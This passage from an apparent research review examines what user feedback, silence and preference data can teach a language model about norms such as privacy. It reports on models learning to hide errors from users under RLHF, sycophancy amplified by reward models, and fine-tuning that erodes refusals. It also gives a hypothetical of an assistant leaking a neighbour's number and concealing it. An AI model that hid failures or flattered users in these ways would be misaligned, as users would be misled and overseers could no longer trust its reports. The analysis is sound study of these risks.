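Zhang and colleagues then collected Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. For the opening prompt of each conversation, three of the four answers came from negatively correlated sampling and the fourth was Llama's default. Its annotators received the same instruction as PRISM's, to start conversations about values, so the two datasets are useful to compare.

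Movva and colleagues compared them and five others without deciding beforehand what to look for. They turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, subtracted one list from the other in each pair, and used the differences to train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that breaks a complicated signal into a few recurring features. A language model then described each feature in words, and a regression estimated how much it changed an answer's chance of being preferred, with length held constant.

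PRISM's pairs of answers mostly differed in style, tone, and whether the model engaged with a sensitive question at all. Community Alignment's differed more in content, such as whether they recommended luxury or budget options. Movva and colleagues attribute this to the sampling methods, which seems likely given the identical instructions. Developers can run the first part of the analysis to check whether a dataset has the variation they need before they pay anyone to choose between answers. However, the analysis is too coarse for studying a norm the model already satisfies. It learns 32 features per dataset, of which about four are active in a typical pair, so a difference that occurs in two pairs per thousand would probably not get its own feature.

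When a dataset does contain contrasts, people may prefer the worse answer. On Arena, refusing a request lowered an answer's win rate by 31 percentage points, often in favour of a toxic answer. The two answers differed in whether they refused in 16% of pairs. In Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, going along with a violent or illegal request lowered the win rate by 14 points. Developers commonly mix the two datasets, so they may be training on contradictory signals. Because the Arena data already contained the contrasts, Movva and colleagues could repair it by relabelling the harmful examples, which improved safety on RewardBench 2 by 37% without lowering overall performance.

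### Recovering written principles from choices

Another way to find out what a dataset can teach is to try to write down the rules behind its labels. In constitutional AI, developers give a language model a list of principles, called a constitution, and the model uses it to judge answers. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) instead starts from people's choices and looks for a short list of principles that lets a language model reproduce those choices.

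The algorithm shows a language model one pair at a time, with the preferred answer marked, and prompts it for principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". It groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. A language model then applies each remaining principle to every pair, voting for the first answer, the second, or "not relevant". The algorithm drops principles that don't help reproduce the choices. By default, it also drops those relevant to less than 10% of the pairs, to exclude rules that are too specific. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones, and the top few become the constitution.

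The method can recover preferences that a language model would not assume. Findeis and colleagues took 648 pairs with human labels, reversed every label, and extracted a constitution from half of them. A model using this constitution matched 61% of the reversed labels in the other half, compared with 34% without it. The method also reveals habits that annotators may not be aware of. In one set of Arena data, the principle of choosing the answer that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" applied to 97% of pairs and matched people's choices in 57% of those.

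It could not recover the privacy norm from the pair of answers about Dan. A language model asked why the user preferred the answer suggesting a note through Dan's door might propose choosing the more helpful or less curt answer. The model would have no reason to propose withholding phone numbers, because both answers do that. If a developer added that principle by hand, the vote on this pair would be "not relevant". Over the whole dataset, the principle would apply to about 0.2% of the pairs where someone asks for private details, one fiftieth of the default threshold.

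Lowering the threshold would help only if the data contained contrasts, since otherwise the opposite principle would fit the choices just as well. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge more generally that several constitutions may explain the same data equally well, and that a principle can match people's choices without being the reason for them. So a recovered constitution that doesn't mention privacy is no evidence that users don't care about it.

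A follow-up toolkit makes the problem easier to measure. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, have a language model go through pairs of answers and mark which one shows more of a given trait, such as politeness or confidence. A trait's relevance is the share of pairs in which the annotating model picks one answer over the other. To find out how strongly people's choices favour the trait, the toolkit multiplies relevance by Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance:

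$$\text{strength} = \kappa \times \text{relevance}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed rate of agreement between people's choices and the trait, and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the rate expected by chance. Kappa cannot exceed 1, so strength cannot exceed relevance. In Arena data, structured formatting had a strength of 0.17. If only 0.2% of pairs contain one answer that follows a norm and one that doesn't, the norm's strength can be at most 0.002, even if people prefer the compliant answer every time. A trait nobody cares about would have almost the same strength.

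The toolkit also comes close to directly measuring a norm that models already satisfy. Ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google answered 500 prompts that people had entered in Arena, and the researchers paired each answer with one from GPT-4o. The main annotating model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked the 4,971 usable comparisons for 40 traits and found that one trait, being more offensive, applied to none of them. If the comparisons were independent, the true rate would be below about 0.06%, with 95% confidence.

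The 4,971 pairs are not fully independent, because the ten models answered the same prompts. The researchers had also removed offensive prompts, which are the ones most likely to draw an offensive answer. And it is harder to decide whether a trait applies at all than to decide which answer shows more of it. Two human annotators who labelled ten other traits agreed only modestly on whether a trait applied, with an average kappa of 0.34, compared with 0.60 on which answer showed more of it. Even so, asking people to vote on these pairs would probably reveal almost nothing about how much they mind offensive answers.

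### Who gives feedback, and when

Feedback on a released model depends on which users choose to react and which answers they see. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training models with users' complaints, puts the share of users willing to give explicit feedback, such as ratings, at 1 to 3%. It adds that these users often hold strong positive or negative opinions. Researchers therefore also look for signs of satisfaction in the conversations themselves.

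*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to search 148,715 multi-turn conversations from WildChat for signs that users were satisfied or dissatisfied. GPT-4 found at least one satisfied message in 3.7% of the conversations and at least one dissatisfied message in 9.1%. Wang and colleagues use the same labels but count 88,920 unique conversations, and they report 5% satisfied and 12% dissatisfied. Dissatisfaction was more than twice as common on either count. A complaint led to a revised answer that satisfied the user in only 491 cases, each of which gives a ready-made pair of a worse and a better answer.

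These percentages depend heavily on what counts as feedback. Liu and colleagues hand-labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations from WildChat and LMSYS. Well over half of these messages contained feedback, probably because they also count rephrasing a request or asking for missing information as negative feedback. Automatic labelling can also miss a lot, as GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback in the same conversations. Positive feedback was rare in the hand-labelled conversations too, so the imbalance between positive and negative feedback is more consistent than the totals.

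Some of the praise rewards bad behaviour. Liu and colleagues found that requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. In the examples they read, users tended to praise the model for not refusing an improper request. In LMSYS, some users praised the model to encourage it while trying to talk it out of its safety rules.

But this was only a tendency, and the difference in toxicity was small and relied on the imperfect automatic labels. In WildChat, the requests that led to praise were also the best written on average, so much of that praise may have been sincere thanks for a good answer to a demanding request. Refusals did not cause most of the complaints either. They made up less than 3% of answers and were about as common among praised answers as among criticised ones. Arena's voters may object to refusals more because they can see another model's answer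 to the same request.

Shi and colleagues built training pairs by having models write improved answers that followed each user's stated wishes. Some users wanted explicit content, so the researchers also told the models to keep responses safe, and a moderation filter removed some conversations. Any lesson about safety in the improved answers therefore came largely from the researchers, not from the users' feedback.

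An older chatbot, BlenderBot 3, at first received more praise than criticism. Meta put it on a public website in August 2022, with thumbs up and thumbs down buttons for each message. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) reports that early users of the largest version liked 4.0% of its messages. The two most common complaints were that a message was off topic (1.15% of messages) and that it was incorrect or nonsensical (1.1%). By mid-November, likes only slightly outnumbered dislikes. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, analysed about 2.8 million of the bot's messages from the first three and a half months and found that users had liked 2.26% of them and disliked about 2.20%. They also found that 31% of users had given some feedback, far more than the 1 to 3% that Wang and colleagues estimated.

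So it is not always true that users only complain. The buttons may explain part of the difference, since tapping a thumbs up is easier than typing a compliment. Praise also carried some information about quality. Paid annotators rated 90% of the liked messages as good, compared with 82.5% of the messages with no feedback.

The interface limited what could be learned from that praise, because it offered a menu of reasons only after a thumbs down. One option was that the message was inappropriate. Users chose it for only 0.1% of messages, while the paid annotators judged 1.1% of a sample inappropriate. Of the messages users had flagged this way, the annotators rated 46% as good.

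Typed praise is seldom more specific about which standard an answer met. Shi and colleagues looked for nine signs of satisfaction, including gratitude, praise, humour and a positive end to the conversation, none of which identifies a standard. Their nine signs of dissatisfaction are more informative, and include factual errors, insufficient detail and style.

Asking people for their reasons helps, but they tend to mention what set the chosen answer apart. Community Alignment's annotators explained 44% of their choices in writing. Movva and colleagues checked 5,000 of the explained comparisons and found that 60% of the explanations matched at least one of the features on which the two answers differed most. For randomly chosen features that were not active in the pair, the figure was 33%. A user grateful for the city's noise line number might well say so, but is unlikely to add that the assistant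 was right not to share Dan's number.

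## Can the absence of a complaint be read as approval?

Most conversations with an assistant contain neither praise nor complaint. If users would have objected to a violation, their silence is some evidence that there wasn't one, and developers have far more silence than any other kind of feedback. The best arguments for using silence as feedback come from robotics, where researchers have trained robots on what people leave alone as well as what they correct.

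### The unbroken vase

People easily forget to mention a preference that the world already satisfies. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, give the example of Alice, who tells her household robot to go to the purple door and doesn't think to mention the vase in its path. A robot that earns reward only for reaching the door will walk through the vase.

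However, Alice has been walking around this room for some time, and the vase is still in one piece. Suppose that if she didn't care about it, she would knock it over on one walk in five. After 20 walks, the chance of finding it intact would be about 1%. If she did care, it would almost certainly be intact. The robot therefore has good reason to conclude that she cares, although she has never said so. It can't tell whether she minds people walking on the carpet, which would look the same either way.

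The algorithm that makes this inference is called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past. It looks for the weights θ that make the room, as the robot finds it, most probable:

$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau \,\to\, s_0} p(\tau \mid \theta)$$

Here *s*<sub>0</sub> is the state of the room when the robot starts work, and each τ is a history of Alice's moves that could have led to it. The weights θ describe how much she likes or dislikes each feature of the room, such as broken vases, carpets and doors. The algorithm assumes that she usually picks moves that suit her weights, and nearly always when a lot depends on the choice. The robot then plans its route using the inferred reward plus the reward for reaching the door.

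In the test, the room was a small grid and the robot knew where Alice had started. The algorithm gave broken vases a negative weight, and the robot walked around the vase. It also gave carpets a small positive weight, only because Alice's likely routes crossed them. In another test, the robot had no task. It found two apples in a basket that had started out empty, and it correctly went to pick more.

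Then the researchers put the vase on the robot's route but far from any route that Alice would sensibly have taken. This time the algorithm gave broken vases a weight near zero, and the robot broke the vase. Alice had no reason to go near the vase, so finding it intact was no evidence that she cared about it.

An assistant that withholds phone numbers in 999 of 1,000 answers where the norm applies is a bit like Alice's room. Such consistency would be a strange coincidence if nobody had wanted it. Someone who knew nothing about the developers' intentions could infer from this behaviour that privacy probably matters to them. This seems a sound reason to be careful with the existing behaviour of a well-trained model. But the evidence comes from the developers' earlier work on the model, and users' silence adds little to it.

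Shah and colleagues also acknowledge that this inference misses preferences people haven't had to act on. People want the atmosphere to contain oxygen, but they didn't put it there, so a robot that looks for signs of human effort would not learn this preference. A good habit that a language model picked up by chance in pretraining would be a similar case. The robots in the study also had an easier task than a language model's developers, because they were given exact information about how their small worlds worked and which features might matter.

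### Supervisors who don't step in

In another line of research, robots learn from people who watch them and can take over at any moment. In *Learning from Interventions*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues describe an expert teaching a rally car to drive itself. The expert sits back while the car stays near the middle of the track, takes over when it starts to skid off, and hands back control once it has recovered. With an earlier method, the car learned only from the stretches in which the expert drove, so it learned how to recover from a skid but not to avoid getting into one.

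Spencer and colleagues use the rest of the drive as well. They assume that the expert regards some actions in some situations as good enough, and doesn't intervene while the car keeps to these, even if she would have driven differently. As soon as the car does something that isn't good enough, she takes over. If *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the estimated cost of taking action *a* in situation *s*, the absence and presence of an intervention become two constraints:

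$$Q(s,a) \le B \ \text{ if the expert lets the car drive}, \qquad Q(s,a) > B \ \text{ just before she takes over}$$

When the estimate is on the wrong side of the threshold *B*, training penalises it by its distance from *B*. Another term trains the car to copy the expert's actions during the recovery. In driving tests, the system learned from scratch to avoid collisions, using about a minute of expert control.

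In this model, silence shows only that an action was no worse than some limit, which depends on the supervisor. It doesn't rank the actions within that limit. Schmittle, Choudhury and Srinivasa (2021), in *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback*, varied the limit in simulations of a small robotic car following fixed paths through houses, with a teacher programmed to keep it away from stairs and chairs. The teacher corrected the car only when the loss from its chosen action exceeded the limit, and the researchers tried five values from 0 to 1. They also read silence more cautiously than Spencer and colleagues, making no update when there was no correction.

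At a threshold of 0, the teacher corrected every departure from its own choice, and the car's path came closest to what the teacher wanted. As the threshold rose, corrections became rarer and the path got worse, until the car followed the line regardless of the stairs or chairs. With the threshold at 1, corrections still became less frequent over time, as they would have if the car had learned the task, so anyone who counted only corrections could have mistaken the teacher's tolerance for successful training.

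A robot can avoid all objections while failing at its task. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) trained a simulated lunar lander whose supervisor stopped it whenever it came down too fast near the ground. When its only aim was to avoid being stopped, the lander learned to stay away from the ground. They show that only the best policy avoids intervention if the supervisor stops every action that differs from the best one, but that a huge number of policies, many of them useless, avoid it if she objects only to a single bad move.

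They penalise the learner for moving away from an earlier policy that already knows something about the task, much as the KL penalty does for a language model. With this penalty, the lander learned to land. But when the earlier policy had learned only from the interventions, the penalty barely changed its success rate of nearly 50%. The earlier policy helps by supplying information that the interventions lack.

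Human supervisors don't have a fixed threshold for intervening. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, cite their own earlier finding that people step in sooner, and sometimes needlessly, when a robot seems more competent. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, therefore seem right to model how interventions come about and to learn from both their presence and their absence. To do the same for an assistant's users, developers would need to know how likely a user is to report a violation. A chatbot's user may not read to the end of the answer, unlike a rally driver, who watches the car constantly and has to deal with any crash.

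### How much silence lowers the violation rate

Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. Let *v* be the violation rate among all answers where the norm applies, and *d* the probability that a user reports a violation when there is one. Assume for now that nobody reports a violation that didn't happen. Then:

$$P(\text{violation} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{v(1-d)}{1 - vd}$$

The numerator is the share of all answers that violate the norm and go unreported, and the denominator is the share of all answers that go unreported.

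Suppose the assistant violates some norm in 100 of every 1,000 answers, a prior rate of 0.1. If users report 90% of violations, 10 violations remain among the 910 unreported answers, a rate of about 0.011, or roughly a ninth of the prior rate. If users report only 2% of violations, 98 remain among 998 unreported answers, a rate of about 0.098, so the absence of a complaint gives developers almost no information about whether an answer violated the norm.

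Silence across many conversations could in principle make up for weak evidence in each one, but how much it shows depends on the reporting rate. Suppose that 10,000 conversations in which the norm applies produce no reports. With a reporting rate of 90%, the developers can be 95% confident that the violation rate is below about 0.03%. With a reporting rate of 2%, they can only be confident that it is below about 1.5%, which is 15 times the privacy assistant's actual rate of 1 in 1,000. If retraining raised that assistant's violation rate tenfold, to 1%, a 2% reporting rate would produce an average of two reports in 10,000 conversations, and the developers would have a 14% chance of receiving none.

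These bounds also assume that the developers know the reporting rate. The expected number of reports depends only on the product *vd*, so doubling the violation rate and halving the reporting rate leaves it unchanged. If reports fall after an update, the new model may be better behaved, or its users may have become less likely to notice violations or complain about them.

Data from real conversations suggest that users seldom report failures. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had Claude Opus 4.6 classify 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, after removing adversarial and explicit ones. The model found some kind of failure in 62,557 of them. The user gave no overt sign of a problem in 79% of these and a clear sign in 12%, and the other 9% were mixed. If users never complained when nothing had gone wrong, about 57% of conversations without a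 complaint contained a failure, compared with 63% overall. Silence was therefore very weak evidence that a conversation had gone well.

Failure here is a broad category that includes misunderstanding what the user wanted. Also, 63% of the conversations had only one user message, so those users never replied to the answer. Among longer conversations, the invisible share fell to 50%. Potts and Sudhof also had four recent models answer 2,000 of the single prompts again. Failures fell from 42% to under 10%. Most were still invisible, but that is partly a result of the design, because no user was there to react to the new answers. Visible failure was most strongly associated with software development, where people can often run the code and see that it doesn't work.

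The assumption of no false reports can also fail in a way that reverses the conclusion. Suppose a user wants Dan's phone number, and complains 1% of the time if the assistant discloses it but 10% of the time if the assistant withholds it. With a prior violation rate of 0.1, the rate among conversations without a complaint is about 0.109. For this norm, treating those conversations as successes would slightly favour disclosure.

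Complaints are still useful when people make them. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, collected 1,000 complaints from real conversations and had two models revise the answers, with and without seeing the complaint. The larger model fixed the problem 89% of the time with the complaint and 70% without it, while the smaller model fixed it 53% and 26% of the time. When only the revision made with the complaint fixed the problem, a stronger model comparing the two revisions often chose the wrong one. It preferred the larger model's successful revision only 34% of the time.

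The exact percentages are uncertain because the same stronger model also judged whether each problem had been fixed, and its verdicts on real conversations agreed only weakly with a human's. But the pattern suggests that developers can't always get a language model to supply a complaint that the user didn't make.

### Learning from polite users

*Learning through Discernment*, by Sirisilp Kongsilp, is the most direct test of what happens when a model learns from users' reactions over a long period. In it, small language models do tasks each day and are retrained each night on the attempts a judge accepted as successes. Kongsilp ran 127 of these simulations, some covering a year, and varied the judge.

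Most of the lives took place in WebShop, a simulated online shop. A version of Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters received 30 shopping requests a day, and for each one it had to search, choose a product and buy it. Nightly training changed only a small set of added weights. Its score on regular tests of 50 separate tasks started at about 13 out of 100.

One judge had access to the true outcome. A second read the simulated shopper's reaction without error, counting praise as success and ignoring silence. In other cases the model judged its own attempts, with or without the shopper's words. The last kind of judge was a separate model that saw only the request and the shopper's reaction. Kongsilp built three versions of this judge, and from the second version on, the shoppers behaved more like real people, replying vaguely and giving up politely.

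| Judge | Simulated shopper | Mean score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | Plain | 63 |
| Shopper's reaction, read without error | Plain | 42 |
| The model itself | Plain | 27 |
| The model itself, with the shopper's words | Plain | 23 |
| No learning | Plain | 14 |
| Separate reader, version 1 | Plain | 40 |
| Separate reader, version 2 | Realistic | 23 |
| Separate reader, version 3 | Realistic | 45 |

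When models were judged by the true outcome, their score was still 62 or 63 on day 14 in every experiment. Models that judged themselves improved quickly and then declined. In a separate year-long run, five models that judged themselves with help from the shopper's words peaked at an average of 52 around day 6 and ended at 5, while one that learned from true outcomes finished at 61.

The second reader's average combines very different outcomes. Two of its five lives reached 55 and 57, but the other three fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night and never recovered. That night, each of the three had trained on between one and three failed attempts that the reader had mistaken for successes. In one such attempt, a shopper asked for men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60, and the model bought nothing. The shopper said "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. The reader gave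 the attempt its top score, with 92% confidence. By the end, the models in these three lives had almost stopped buying things.

So few lessons came in on the first night that a single bad one could make up most of the training. Across the three versions of the reader, seven of the 20 lives learned from a failure on the first night, and six of those seven ended at 3 or below. Twelve of the other 13 ended at 28 or above, and the exception never learned anything. This comparison is more convincing than the overall correlation of −0.81 between a life's share of failed lessons and its final score, because a model that has already collapsed produces only failures to learn from.

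The third reader first decided whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result, and ignored thanks for the effort, sarcasm, grudging acceptance and silence. On recorded reactions, it mistook 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups for success, compared with 15.8% for the second reader. It also missed more real approval, recognising 59% of plain acceptances, compared with 70% for the second reader. Four of its five lives scored between 53 and 60 on day 14. The fifth collapsed after learning from a single polite give-up on the first night.

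The four good lives then declined to between 36 and 44 by day 30, and to between 9 and 22 by day 60, although at most 10% of their lessons were failures. They had only about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 for the models that learned from true outcomes. This shortage may explain the decline, although some earlier lives had held their gains for two weeks on even fewer lessons. Kongsilp leaves the cause open and suggests testing this explanation by limiting a model that learns from true outcomes to two lessons a day.

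In the simulation, whether a shopper's silence was evidence of success depended on the kind of silence. Shoppers said nothing at all 20% of the time, whatever the model had bought, so this silence was no evidence either way. But they moved on to their next request without comment only when the purchase was at least mostly right. Moving on was therefore strong evidence of success, and the third reader discarded it. Real shoppers may not behave this way, since people also move on because they have given up.

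The other experiment used τ²-bench, a customer service test in which the assistant changes bookings and orders in a database that the customer can't see. The third reader interpreted the customers' reactions correctly, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. In one, a customer asked the assistant to cancel all their upcoming flights, thanked it warmly, and left without knowing that it hadn't completed the task. After 30 days of this training, the success rate of a model with 1.7 billion parameters had fallen from 23% to 4%.

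Models that learned from true outcomes got worse here too. The larger one fell from 23% to 13%. With three lives for each judge, the gap between 13% and 4% could be chance. About three quarters of the correct lessons were about airlines, where the models succeeded most often. The larger model improved on airline tasks but fell from 32% to 10% on telecom tasks, which it never practised. That fall resembles erosion more than the collapses do, because no lesson was wrong and none was about telecom. However, Kongsilp didn't run this test on a model without learning for comparison, and the tests were small.

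The shoppers and customers were all simulated, and Kongsilp designed the third reader after seeing how the second had failed. The models were tiny and were mostly learning a skill they lacked, whereas a satisfied norm is one a model already follows well. The results therefore don't show how fast a large assistant would lose its discretion, but they do show that a reader of reactions can be accurate about what users feel and still select mostly failures.

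### Visible and hidden breaches

A lack of complaints is evidence that an assistant follows a norm only if users can recognise a violation and would mind it. Users can easily tell when an assistant switches to the wrong language halfway through an answer, ignores a word limit or insults them, and these things bother them. If thousands of people use an assistant and hardly anyone complains about such behaviour, it probably doesn't happen often. Even then, the developers need some idea of how many annoyed users leave without complaining.

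Other violations are hidden from the user. Suppose the assistant can use websites, and the user asks it to report Dan's barking dog to the city. It finds Dan's private number and enters it in a public complaint form, then tells the user only that it has filed the complaint, so the user thinks it did the job well. A confident factual error can be just as hard to notice, even when the user reads every word of it, because the user may not know enough to recognise it.

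When people can't see a model's violations, training on their reactions can teach the model to hide them. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what RLHF learns when people see only part of what a model did. Each person forms a belief about what happened and judges the expected value under that belief, so training rewards whatever looks good to them. In the paper's example, an assistant tries to install software and fails. If it hides the error message, the user can't tell whether the installation failed or the assistant left the system alone. A user who assumes the best will prefer the log without the error, so the assistant learns to hide errors.

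Lang and colleagues prove a result for cases where what happened fully determines what people see. If a model is optimal as judged by those people but not truly optimal, then compared with the best possible model, it leads people to overestimate its results more, gives up some real value to make a better impression, or does both. Apparent and real value would match if people knew exactly how the model behaves in general and reasoned perfectly from that. Lang and colleagues consider this unrealistic, which is a good reason to measure violation rates separately instead of relying on people's reactions.

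Users may not report a violation that harms someone else, even when they can see it clearly, as when a user asks for another person's phone number and gets it. Users can also like violations that are bad for them, as many did when GPT-4o flattered them. In these cases even explicit approval is poor evidence that the model followed the norm, and the absence of a complaint is unlikely to be better evidence.

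Privacy can fail in all of these ways, so it is a particularly bad norm to judge by the absence of complaints. Developers can avoid the problem by randomly sampling conversations in which the norm applied, including those that drew no complaints, and checking the answers themselves. The result doesn't depend on how often users report failures, and comparing it with the complaints would let developers estimate that rate for each norm.

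## How can retraining weaken a behaviour that the data never mention?

Feedback without contrasts favours neither keeping a norm nor dropping it. Under simple conditions, retraining on such feedback does not change the violation rate at all. The norm erodes only when one of those conditions fails.

### The case for no erosion

Suppose that training with a KL penalty of strength β works perfectly and can set the answers to each prompt separately. The resulting model is:

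$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

*Z*(*x*) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Lambert derives the formula by rearranging the objective into a single KL divergence, between the new model and the right-hand side, plus a term that doesn't depend on the new model. That divergence is smallest when the new model matches the right-hand side. Physicists know this form as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to control theory work by Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007), and adds that language model researchers largely rediscovered it.

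Training therefore multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the answer's reward. The effect on a norm follows from adding up the answers that break it and the answers that keep it. The odds of a violation are its probability divided by the probability of keeping the norm, and after training they become:

$$\text{odds}_{\text{new}} = \text{odds}_{\text{ref}} \times \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\left[e^{r/\beta}\mid \text{norm broken}\right]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\left[e^{r/\beta}\mid \text{norm kept}\right]}$$

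Suppose the reward model gives privacy no weight, and answers that disclose private details are no fuller, warmer or shorter than the rest. The two averages are then equal and the fraction is 1. An assistant that disclosed something once in 1,000 answers before retraining will do so at the same rate afterwards, however hard the developers optimise. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves an equivalent result for any behaviour that an answer either shows or doesn't. On a given prompt, the behaviour becomes more common if and only if the average of exp(*r*/β) is higher among answers that show it than among those that don't.

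Equal average rewards aren't quite enough to keep violations from becoming more common, because the exponential gives extra weight to the highest scores. Suppose violations and other answers have the same average reward and bell-shaped distributions, but the standard deviation is 0.5 points for violations and 0.4 for the rest. At β = 0.2, the odds of a violation triple.

### Violations that score higher

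The assumption that violations are otherwise no better can easily be false. When a user asks for Dan's number, an answer that supplies it looks more complete than one that doesn't. A reward model that has learned from compliant pairs to favour complete answers will probably score the disclosure higher. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes the general problem that reward models fitted to limited feedback inaccurately score inputs they haven't seen.

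If violating answers score 1 point higher than otherwise similar compliant ones, training multiplies the odds of a violation by exp(1/β). Starting from a rate of 0.1%, the result depends heavily on the strength of the penalty:

| β | Odds multiplied by | New violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.16% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.73% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 13% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 96% |

Whether a value of β is safe depends on the size of the rewards, because only the ratio of reward to β matters. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

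Shapira and colleagues point out that the change in a behaviour's rate is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the starting rate, so rates near 0 or 1 hardly change. A norm the model already follows should therefore change little when optimisation is weak. But the other factors in their formula grow exponentially as β falls and optimisation gets stronger. At β = 0.2, a linear approximation gives a new rate of 0.6%, while the exact rate is 13%.

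Some reward models favour violations. For each of a set of factual questions in which the user leans towards a wrong answer, Shapira and colleagues had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then sampled ordinary answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As they sampled more answers, agreement became more common on the prompts where it had scored higher on average and rarer on the others.

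That supports the direction the formula predicts. The size of the effect doesn't carry over to privacy, because avoiding sycophancy is not a norm that models already satisfy. Picking the best of *N* samples also optimises rare behaviours only mildly. It can raise a behaviour's rate by at most a factor of *N*, since the model has to produce an answer before anyone can select it.

By the same calculation, subtracting 1 point from every violation would cancel the advantage in the table and hold the rate at 0.1%. Shapira and colleagues prove that a correction of this kind prevents the increase while changing the trained model as little as possible. The reward model therefore needs to learn only enough of the norm's full weight of 5 to offset whatever violations gain in other ways.

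### Prompts that share parameters

The formula assumes that training can adjust the answers to each prompt independently, but a real model uses the same parameters to answer every prompt. A training step that makes recipes clearer also slightly changes how the assistant responds to a request for Dan's number.

Consider a small step that makes answer *y* to prompt *x* more likely. Its effect on the log-probability of another answer *y*′, to another prompt *x*′, is approximately:

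$$\Delta \log \pi(y'\mid x') \approx \eta\,\big\langle \nabla \log \pi(y'\mid x'),\ \nabla \log \pi(y\mid x)\big\rangle$$

Here η is the step size. Each gradient ∇ is a list of how much a small increase in each parameter would raise that answer's log-probability. The angle brackets denote the inner product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. If the same parameter changes favour both answers, the inner product is positive and both become more likely. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) proves that, to this approximation, training on the recipe changes the disclosure's log-probability as much as training on the disclosure would change the recipe's.

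Suppose that training on friendly, direct answers raises the log-probability of disclosing a phone number by 0.001 at each step. After 1,000 steps, the disclosure is about 2.7 times as likely, even though no training prompt asked for a phone number. The KL penalty gives limited protection because developers compute it on the training prompts, which may include few requests for private details.

In a model with billions of parameters, two unrelated gradients are usually almost at right angles, so training on unrelated prompts initially has little effect on a behaviour such as refusing harmful requests. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that this protection doesn't last. The behaviour is most sensitive to changes along a few directions in parameter space. Training may start at right angles to these directions, but its path can bend towards them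 as the parameters move.

Springer and colleagues prove that when the training path does bend, movement along the sensitive directions grows at least as fast as the square of the training time *t*. The damage grows with the square of that movement, and therefore with *t*⁴, so doubling a short training run would multiply the damage by about 16. The theorem assumes that the path bends, so it does not show how often this damage happens. They also measured how far fine-tuning had moved models along the sensitive directions. When they trained all the parameters, this measure separated most of the damaging datasets from the harmless ones, but it did not do so reliably with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights.

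Experiments also suggest that opposing gradients are not the main cause of damage. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) took models that refused nearly all harmful requests and fine-tuned them on 100 harmless examples. The share of unsafe answers rose from near zero to as much as 85.7%, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. The damage was similar whether the researchers chose examples whose gradients conflicted strongly with safety, examples with little conflict, or random examples. Inside a damaged model, the signal for refusing still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for complying now rose earlier and ended higher.

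The size of the gradients may matter more. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), models fine-tuned on harmless examples with large gradients retained 62 to 72% of their alignment, while those fine-tuned on examples with moderate gradients retained 83 to 88%.

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) offers a reason why a norm that a model almost always keeps could be prone to drift. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate given answers, and each step makes the given answer more likely and whatever the model would otherwise have written less likely. If the model would otherwise have kept the norm, most of the lost probability comes from answers that keep it. Huang and colleagues call this downward push the rebound force. In their formula, the training answers also exert a separate driving force, which cancels the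 rebound force on average when the model imitates a random sample of its own answers.

These experiments all used supervised fine-tuning, usually on answers the model had not written. Training on feedback more often uses the model's own answers and a KL penalty, and Lambert cites evidence that reinforcement learning makes models forget less than supervised fine-tuning does. The 85.7% figure is therefore a poor guide to how much ordinary feedback would erode a behaviour, but it does show that training data can damage a behaviour without containing any examples of it.

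### A smaller share of the reward

Developers usually combine several rewards, so a norm can also weaken because the reward that supports it counts for less. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI gave this as part of its early explanation for the sycophantic GPT-4o update. The company said the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, weakened the primary reward that had been limiting sycophancy.

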